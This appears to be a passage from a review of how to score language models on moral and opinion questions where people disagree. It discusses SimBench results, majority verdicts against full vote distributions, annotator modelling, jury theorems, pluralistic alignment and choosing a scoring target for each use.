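SimBench covers more models and subjects than either of these studies. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on its 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than giving every answer the same probability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, both at about 34.5. Ten models scored below 0.

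Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by the entropy of the human answers and found that the average gain from instruction tuning shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94 over 13 pairs of models. A correlation between group averages can be much stronger than the pattern on individual questions. In a regression on about 208,000 individual predictions, entropy, model and dataset together explained only 17% of the variation in total variation distance.

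Hu and colleagues explain the trade-off by the direction in which training measures KL divergence, because swapping the two distributions changes the result. Training on raw text heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to an answer that people give. Later training with human feedback penalises it more for giving probability to answers that are unlikely under the target distribution. If people split 60/40 between two answers and a model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99, the divergence is 1.175 in the direction used for raw text and 0.459 in the direction used for human feedback.

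The direction of the divergence can't be the whole mechanism for a question with two answers, because the divergence is zero in both directions when the model matches its target. Training also changes the target. In the standard form of this training, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60, the reward for "wrong" is 1 higher than for "not wrong", and β is 0.5. The odds of "wrong" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so this modest difference in reward raises its probability to 0.92.

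Hu and colleagues separated this effect from the benefits of tuning with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the entropy of the model's predictions. Tuning lowered entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.60 points, so the drop in entropy led to a loss of about 1.74 points. Tuning's other effects added 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction following, for a net gain of 4.72 points.

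Better instruction following may explain only part of the 6.46-point difference, because the tuned models also wrote out percentages while the untuned ones were scored on token probabilities. The analysis also assumes that no variable left out of the regressions affects both entropy and score.

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, may do well on divided questions only because their predictions are close to uniform on every question. None of those in the 13 pairs scored much above 15, so their predictions were on average little better than a uniform guess. A uniform guess, like the constant 50/50 answer in the forum test, gets closer to the human answers as those answers approach an even split. A base model with near-uniform predictions throughout would therefore overtake a tuned model on the most divided questions without distinguishing them from questions on which people agree.

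### The moral dilemmas in SimBench

Two of SimBench's 20 datasets consist of moral dilemmas. One samples 500 questions from the Moral Machine, with an average of about 4,600 responses per question. The other has three classic trolley problems, which SimBench presents to the models in 15 versions. Hu and colleagues don't report the effect of instruction tuning separately for either dataset.

The leading models did worse on the Moral Machine than on ordinary opinion surveys. The regression, which also includes weaker models and adjusts for how divided people were, only partly supports this. Error, measured by total variation distance, was about 0.06 higher on the Moral Machine than on OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, but slightly lower than on the African, European and Latin American surveys. Hu and colleagues found the same weakness on questions about gambles and suggest that models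 are better at predicting what people say they believe than what they would choose.

The trolley problems don't fit that explanation well. They also ask what someone should do when lives are at stake, yet their adjusted distance was about 0.12 lower than the Moral Machine's. Models may have learned the usual answers to these famous problems from published discussions, although three dilemmas are too few to show this.

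### High agreement with different reasons

Recent models look much more similar to people when tests use only the majority verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all matched the majority label on nearly 89% of ETHICS items. Agreement was 91% to 94% on commonsense morality but 82% to 88% on justice.

Pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time, which implies that all three annotators agreed on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the rest. The models could therefore have matched every unanimous verdict and still missed 11% of the labels. However, they did miss some clear cases. For example, all three annotators thought it reasonable for the truck seller to expect the customer's recommendation, but all three leading models disagreed.

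The researchers also asked the annotators and models for their reasons. In one deontology item, someone who ought to pay at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across all deontology items, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common reason, at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

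The annotators also often gave different reasons from one another. On commonsense morality, the average overlap between two annotators' lists of moral principles was 0.42, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.35 between annotators and models. For deontology, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Most of the low overlap between people and models therefore reflects how differently people explain the same verdict. The models' systematic preference for "morally wrong" is stronger evidence that they judge these cases differently from people.

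A model that rejects the toll-booth excuse because theft is wrong may accept an equally irrelevant excuse on a new item if that excuse involves no wrongdoing. Scoring the model's answer to the original item against the majority verdict or the full distribution of votes would not reveal this.

### Estimating a hidden label from disagreement

Skorski and Landowska based their target on the assumption that each text has a hidden true label, such as whether it expresses concern about fairness, and that annotators differ in how reliably they detect it. This target differs from both the majority verdict and the distribution of votes. The texts were tweets, news and Reddit comments, and the main models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

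Their method estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true label is k. The probability that text i has the true label k is then proportional to

π_k × Π_j θ_jk(y_ij)

where π_k is how common the label is, y_ij is the label that annotator j gave, and θ_jk(y_ij) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when k is true.

On average, the annotators missed 52.7% of the values that were present and reported 10.1% of those that were absent. Suppose three such annotators read a text that is equally likely to express fairness or not, and only one of them reports it. The likelihood of this is 0.473 × 0.527² = 0.131 if fairness is present and 0.101 × 0.899² = 0.082 if it is absent. The probability that fairness is present is therefore 62%, although two of the three annotators didn't report it.

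By this standard, the models typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the values that were present and wrongly reported 16.1% of those that were absent. The percentile ranks are coarse on the Reddit comments, which had only six annotators. The models did less well at deciding whether a text had any moral content, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom on this for the Reddit comments.

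The method treats differences between annotators as evidence of how reliable they are and scores the model against a single label, so it doesn't reward a model for reproducing disagreement. That is reasonable if annotators overlook values that a text clearly expresses. But if the method were applied to verdicts on a contested story, it would count a sincere minority as unreliable. The high ranks therefore show that the models are good at recognising moral language, but give little evidence of whether they can predict a divided vote.

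### Whether larger models score better

Larger models tend to score better on distributional tests, but mainly after instruction tuning. The table gives SimBench scores for two model families, with sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

| Model family | Size | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 1.2 | 16.6 |
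| Llama 3.1 | 405 | – | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Tuning lowered the scores of the smallest models and raised those of the larger ones. Before tuning, size made little difference for Qwen2.5, and larger Llama 3.1 models scored no better than smaller ones. The tuned models have to estimate a group's percentages and write them down, which may require a more capable model than a method that reads the model's token probabilities. Even after tuning, larger models don't always score higher. The tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, for example, scored about the same.

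More reasoning before answering didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with extended reasoning and 40.8 without it, and o4-mini gained only about one point at a higher reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is too rational for models to use it to imitate people who answer by rules of thumb.

Under the majority target, the evidence that larger models do better is weaker. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Gemma's agreement with the majority rose from 0.785 at 12 billion parameters to 0.859 at 27 billion. Nearly all of the gain came from the utilitarianism subset, where the smaller model scored 0.505, about chance, and the larger one scored 0.879. The average over the other four subsets was 0.85 at both sizes, and the larger model did worse on justice. GaMS, a Slovene-centred family built on Gemma, scored 0.799 and 0.800 at the same two sizes.

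A larger model has little room to improve on items where smaller models already match nearly every verdict. It has more room on divided items, but whether its score improves depends on the target. If it picks the majority verdict more often and with more certainty, its accuracy will rise, but its predicted probabilities may move further from the distribution of human votes.

Neither SimBench nor ETHICS isolates contested moral cases, because SimBench mixes morals with many other subjects and ETHICS mostly contains items on which people agree. Takemoto and Kirgis compared models on moral questions and reached opposite conclusions about size, but they measured distance from average human preferences or ratings, so their results don't show whether larger models reproduce a split in human judgments. In the kidney study's small test on individual decisions, Gemma 3 scored 54% with 4 billion parameters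 and 56% with 27 billion before fine-tuning, and 69% and 72% afterwards.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Some newer models still give a narrow range of answers, as Wu and colleagues found with Claude Opus in 2026.

Models from late 2026 also appear to judge people more kindly than human participants do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026 by having them rate people's motives and character on a six-point scale. Only Opus 5.5 reasoned briefly before each rating, which could explain some differences between the models.

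Although rating a motive is different from judging an action, some people condemn an action because they think it was malicious. A model that rarely rates motives as malicious may therefore underestimate how many people will condemn an action. Sampling more answers from the model wouldn't correct this error, because its whole distribution of answers is shifted in one direction.

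## Choosing a target: why people disagree and what the model is for

The right target for a divided vote depends on why people disagreed and what the model is for. If half the annotators misread a story, reproducing their mistake doesn't make a model better, but if the split comes from different values, a model that ignores one side misrepresents what people think.

### Four causes of an even split

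Suppose a man takes his neighbour's ladder without asking and returns it the same evening. Of 100 annotators, 50 call this wrong and 50 don't. At least four causes could produce this split.

| Cause | What the annotators did | What would happen on a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Half skimmed the story and thought he kept the ladder | They would withdraw their answers |
| Missing facts | Half assumed that the neighbours share their tools, half assumed that they don't | Answers would converge once the story said which was true |
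| Indecision | Everyone saw both sides and picked one almost at random | Many people would switch |
| Settled differences | Half object to taking things without asking even when it does no harm, half don't | Everyone would answer as before |

The vote count is the same in every row, so neither the majority verdict nor the label distribution shows why people disagreed. Real splits can also have several causes. To separate them, researchers have to ask people again, add facts, collect explanations or record who gave which answer.

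Scruples lets commenters ask for more information, but only 2.1% of its judgments are requests for it. That figure probably understates how often facts are missing, because a commenter who fills a gap with a guess will vote for one of the other verdicts. In the ladder story, different guesses about the missing fact could split the vote evenly without any annotator asking for it. Supplying the fact and checking whether the votes converge would test this directly.

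### Having annotators check their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated errors from genuine differences by having annotators review their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the group's explanations, shown without names, made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

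One text reports little effort to convert local people in Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. An annotator labeled the claim that the Jesuits helped convert local people as both following from the text and contradicting it, and later rejected the "following" label.

The annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explanations, but they found their own mistakes on 37.6% of the items. Removing these errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so careless error explained part of the disagreement, but much of the disagreement remained. A second check kept an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it, which lowered the average to 1.28. But this second check amounts to another majority vote, so it can remove a sincere minority reading along with the mistakes.

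The method would need a change for moral verdicts. In the second round, the annotators saw each other's explanations, so someone persuaded by a colleague's reasoning could reject their own. On a moral question, that may mean they changed their mind rather than corrected a slip. Annotators could avoid this by reviewing their own explanations before reading anyone else's.

### Asking the same people again

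Attentive people can also be undecided. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked the same people, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should get a kidney. Dickerson and colleagues later gave comparisons from this study to language models.

In the larger of its two experiments, six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes to make the repetition harder to notice. In one comparison, patient A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain ten more years of life. The answers split 52.9% to 47.1%, but each participant gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time on average.

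People who flipped a coin for each of 20 answers would have scored about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. The average and spread of the participants' figures imply that two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time, and two from different people about 50%. Most of this split therefore came from lasting differences between people, and a smaller part from indecision.

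The changes of answer don't look like carelessness. On this comparison, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also switched more often when their priorities, as estimated from their other choices, favored the two patients almost equally. The true rate of indecision may be higher, since the results cover only the 52 of 82 recruits who completed at least half the task.

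### Modelling each annotator

If disagreement were only random error, knowing who gave a label wouldn't help predict it. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested this on 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had tagged for moral concerns such as care and fairness. The task is to recognise moral content rather than give a verdict, but the method would work for verdicts too.

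The method starts with BERT, which gives each tweet one set of scores for three labels: the tweet expresses the virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither. For each annotator, a simple version adds a number to each score to capture that person's general leanings. A fuller version gives every annotator a separate set of weights, so the adjustment can depend on the content of the tweet.

| Model | Macro F1 on individual labels |
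|---|---|
| Same prediction for every annotator | 62.6 |
| Three added numbers per annotator | 66.8 |
| Separate weights per annotator | 72.8 |

At least some of the disagreement was therefore systematic, but it didn't necessarily come from different values. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well, so the first gain may reflect only how readily each person sees moral content in a tweet. The second gain is better evidence of different perspectives, but it could also come from annotators understanding the instructions differently.

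The fuller version predicted the aggregated label substantially worse than ordinary BERT did. To get a single answer from it, Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, including people who had never labelled that kind of tweet. They suggest that this added noise, so the result doesn't prove that a model can't predict both individuals and the majority well. But a tester who looked only at the aggregated label would have rejected the best model of individual judgments.

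### Measuring several causes at once

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine the different causes in one statistical model. The label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on

(μ_j + δ_ij), β_j, ρ_i and σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the shared reading of item j, and δ_ij is annotator i's lasting departure from that reading on that particular item. β_j is the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's general tendency, such as strictness, and σ_ijt covers passing lapses, such as carelessness or tiredness.

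One paper proposes scoring against a single label when item difficulty explains most of the disagreement, and keeping the distribution when lasting differences between annotators do. It then analyses the second round of the VariErr data to estimate how much acceptance of an explanation varied with item difficulty and how much with lasting differences between annotators.

| Source of variation | Variance |
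|---|---|
| The item | 0.94 |
| The person judging the explanation | 1.16 |
| The person who wrote it | 0.02 |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several individual truths better than a single shared one. The evidence is fairly weak. The largest figure reflects that some people accept explanations more readily than others, which could just be leniency. The pairing is the best sign that certain people share a way of reading, and it makes up only a tenth of the total. The study also had only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two might agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

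Neither Scruples nor ETHICS has the repeated judgments and annotator identities that this analysis needs. Without them, the best guide to why annotators disagree is the kind of question they were asked. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* places tasks on a scale from counting words, where disagreement means someone made a mistake, to judgments that draw on personal beliefs, where disagreement is informative. Moral verdicts belong near the personal-belief end, but people make mistakes there too, so a tester who keeps every vote also keeps those mistakes.

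Detailed instructions can remove disagreement while making the test less useful. The same paper describes how researchers who classified television violence achieved high agreement with a strict scheme, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### The case for the majority verdict

When people disagree because they make mistakes, a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the proof to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each of nine people has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives a 73% chance that at least five are right. With more voters, the probability approaches 1. If a community splits 60/40, the majority in a sample of nine would likewise match the community's majority 73% of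 the time. Condorcet's theorem adds the assumption that the majority side is correct.

The theorem therefore requires that one answer is right regardless of the vote, that voters are more often right than wrong, and that their votes are independent. Independence can fail even when voters never speak to each other, because they may all have read the same misleading account. On the forum, every commenter reads only the narrator's side of the quarrel.

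Suppose each person is right 75% of the time on seven stories in ten, but only 25% of the time on the other three, because the narrator has left something out. The average is still 60%. A majority vote of nine people is now right 68% of the time instead of 73%, and even a majority vote of a million would be right only 70% of the time, because it would get nearly all the misleading stories wrong.

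Dietrich (2008) argues that the premises of competence and independence are never justified together. To make the votes independent, one has to hold the shared influences fixed, for example by considering only stories with the same misleading omission. But in some of those cases people are more often wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) use premises they consider defensible to prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups, as in the example above.

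Differences in values can undermine the argument at an earlier point. If no verdict on the ladder is right for everyone, the voters have nothing to be competent at. If one verdict is right and some people's values lead them away from it, those people fail the competence condition, and a shared upbringing can lead them to make the same errors, so a majority can be confidently wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem doesn't require an objective moral truth, and that a social standard would be enough if it existed before the vote. Commenters who report what their community accepts give evidence about such a standard, and most of them may well be right about it. In another version of the theorem, voters judge what is right by their own standards, and the collective answer is correct if it is right for most of them. Majority voting can find that answer, but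 the minority hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The majority verdict is also practical when a system must choose between two actions, as when a filter blocks a comment or lets it through, or an assistant carries out a request or refuses. If every person's objection counts equally, the majority's choice leaves the fewest people dissatisfied.

### What the majority verdict hides

A majority key can go against the same people on every item. Suppose a test has 100 items and 100 annotators, and the same 40 people dissent each time. A model with a perfect score always agrees with the other 60 and never with those 40. If the 40 dissenters were instead chosen at random for each item, the same model would agree with each annotator on about 60 items. The vote counts are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires a record of how each annotator voted, which neither the majority label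 nor the label distribution provides.

A majority key also gives a 51/49 split the same weight as a 99/1 split. A tester can instead weight each item by 2c − 1, where c is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, so the 51/49 item gets a weight of 0.02 and the 99/1 item gets 0.98. ETHICS goes further by dropping most of the disputed items.

### The case for the full distribution

The label distribution describes what people think more accurately than a single verdict does, and it shows where they disagree. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model that always returns the same option hides reasonable disagreement. It presents one choice as authoritative, which makes the choice harder for those affected to contest.

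A distributional score rewards a model for copying prejudice. If 70% of a community condemns somebody out of prejudice, the model with the best score gives that verdict a probability of 0.70. A majority key is no better, since it counts the condemnation as the right answer and discards the 30% who rejected it. Neither target can be used to separate prejudice from principle, because that requires a moral argument from outside the votes.

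The seriousness of the problem depends on how developers use the prediction. Someone who wants to warn a family about hostile neighbours needs to know about the prejudice, but developers do harm when they train a model to adopt the crowd's verdicts as its own. Changing who votes can sometimes help. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* argues that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, the evaluation data should represent those users. But the decisions may affect people who don't use the model, such as someone whose comment a filter removes.

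A second objection is that predicting how people will vote is forecasting, not moral judgment. Majority scoring has the same weakness, since a model can learn to guess which side will win. The difference between forecasting and judgment matters less on clear cases, because if a model gives the verdict nearly everyone accepts, they will find its behavior acceptable whatever its reasons.

A third objection applies only to a model that samples its verdicts. On a case that splits people 60/40, two users who describe the same quarrel would get opposite answers 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, with no difference between them to justify it.

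Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model's repeated answers with a crowd's by pointing to how institutions use such systems. If every hospital consults the same model, and it always picks the same patient in a 60/40 case, no hospital makes the choice that 40% of people would have made. This is a real drawback of uniformity, but sampling the model's answers removes it only by letting chance decide who benefits, without telling anyone. A hospital that thinks a random choice is fair should be open about making one.

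### Scoring a verdict and a forecast separately

A tester can answer most of these objections by asking the model two questions. The first is whether the man was wrong to take the ladder, and the second is what percentage of a named group would call it wrong. The tester should ask them in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other.

The tester can use a proper scoring rule to score the forecast on every item against the label distribution. They score the verdict only on clear items, where disagreeing with nearly all annotators suggests a fault. On contested items, the tester can check whether the verdict stays the same when the wording changes, without counting either side as correct.

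A model that always answers "not wrong" about the ladder but predicts that people will split 50/50 would then get credit for predicting their disagreement.

Scoring a model's verdicts separately from its understanding of people keeps a tester from treating a verdict on a contested item as a failure to understand them. Separate scores don't determine which verdict the model should give.

### Scoring by person or by group

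A third kind of target keeps each annotator's answers separate. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition scored predicted distributions in one task and predictions of each annotator's answer in another. For irony, the score in the second task was the share of annotators whose answers the system predicted incorrectly. For graded ratings, Leonardelli and colleagues used the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale.

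Participants' indecision limits how accurately any system can predict their answers. On the closely split kidney comparison, a model that always predicted each participant's usual choice would have been right on only 86.4% of answers.

Scoring a model separately for each group can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example with two equal-sized groups in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on representing varied preferences.

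| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose option A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model assigns each group's answers to the other, yet it matches the whole population perfectly. On a moral test, such a model could predict that most members of a community approve of something that most of them condemn.

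Smaller groups have larger sampling errors. If the eight votes on a typical Scruples story came equally from four groups, each group would have two votes, and the standard error of the share within each group could reach 0.35. Scruples also doesn't record which groups its commenters belong to. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond strongly to a group's name and exaggerate differences that its members don't show.

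A group label may not reveal much about an individual either. Two of the annotators Ren and colleagues compared had similar leanings on care but opposite leanings on fairness, so grouping them by their answers on care would have led to a wrong prediction about one of them on fairness. Group scores are therefore most useful for checking whether a model serves some people worse than others, and least useful for predicting what a particular person thinks.

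### Credit for abstaining

A test can also let the model abstain. Suppose an answer scores 1 point if it matches the verdict of a randomly chosen annotator and 0 if it doesn't, while abstaining scores 0.75. The majority verdict's average score then equals the share of annotators who gave it, so the model does best by giving that verdict when more than 75% of annotators agree and abstaining otherwise. For example, answering scores 0.90 on average on a 90/10 item but only 0.60 on a 60/40 item, where abstaining is better.

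Credit for abstaining has a different effect when the answer key records only the majority label. A model that can predict that label earns a full point for giving it, even on an item that split 51/49, so it gains nothing by abstaining. Abstaining would help only when the model could not reliably predict the majority. Abstentions therefore indicate disagreement among annotators only if the key also keeps the vote split.

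Abstaining on everything earns 0.75 per item, so the tester should also report how often a model abstains on clear items. Dickerson and colleagues treat indecision as meaningful in itself, since it can signal an unresolved moral conflict or a need for further thought. But a model might also abstain because the story lacks a fact or is too hard for it to follow. Separate options for "I need more information" and "people reasonably disagree about this" would help distinguish these cases.

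### Presenting the range of reasonable views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways a model can reflect a variety of views. A distributional model matches how often a population gives each answer, the target that soft labels provide. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.

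The third approach, an Overton score, measures whether a response covers the different positions people hold. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a city may expand its car-free streets, and people might favour a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions or no change. The score depends on whether the response covers all three positions, and a view held by 20% of residents counts as much as one held by 50%.

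A fair test needs to measure both coverage (the share of people's views that the model lists) and the share of the model's listed views that people hold. Coverage alone would reward a model for listing as many positions as possible. For example, if people hold three positions and a model lists five, including two of those three, it covers two thirds of people's views, but three fifths of its list has no support.

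Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable. Vote counts can suggest candidates, but a verdict with 2% of the votes may come from a few misreadings, and one with 30% may rest on prejudice. Counts also leave out the reasons, which a user may need more than the verdicts. For the ladder story, saying "some people say it was wrong" is much less helpful than explaining that some people object to taking things without permission even when no harm results.

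There is still little research on this target. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both what a model should do with disagreement and whose judgments counted. Only four tested for a range of views, and all four used whole populations instead of regions or subgroups. But developers are finding simpler ways to build such models. An earlier system had a separate model summarise the output of several community-specific models, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views directly.

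### Matching the target to the use

**Predicting a community's reaction.** A council that wants to know how residents will react to a new rule needs the label distribution, because the majority verdict is the same whether 40% of residents resent the rule or 5% do. The votes should come from those residents, since forum commenters may judge differently, and it is worth scoring the model separately on each group with enough votes. The model should write out the distribution it predicts, because its own verdict on the rule is not a forecast of how residents will react.

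**Advising a person.** Someone who asks whether they wronged a friend needs to be told plainly if nearly everyone would say they did. If people would be divided, the person needs to know why. A test for an adviser should therefore check whether it gives the right verdict on clear cases and covers the main views on contested ones. The test should also include forecasts of how opinion would split, so that the adviser doesn't present a 95/5 question as an open debate. Matching each user's own opinion is a poor target here. Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents wider disagreement, and an adviser could score well by telling people what they already believe.

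**Acting.** A system that acts must settle on one option, but it doesn't follow that the majority verdict is the best target for its predictions. Suppose that doing something a person considers wrong is k times as bad as needlessly refraining from something that person accepts. If a share p of people would call the action wrong, acting is better only when

p < 1 / (1 + k)

With k at 4, the system should act only if fewer than 20% of people would object. An action that 10% call wrong passes, and one that 40% call wrong doesn't, although the majority accepts both. The system needs the distribution to apply this rule, and a majority key is sufficient only when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. When an action is serious or irreversible and people disagree about it, it is often better for the system to abstain and hand the decision to a person who is accountable for it. A tester should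 then score the final decisions, including whether the system hands over the right cases.

**Comparing models.** A general comparison isn't designed for one particular use, so a single overall score will favour some uses, and readers won't know which. Three separate scores are more informative: agreement with the majority on clear items, accuracy in forecasting the votes on clear items, and the same accuracy on contested items. The tester should choose these measures before seeing the results, because the choice can determine which model ranks first. Scruples has the vote counts needed for all three scores, while the labelled items in ETHICS support only the comparison of verdicts.
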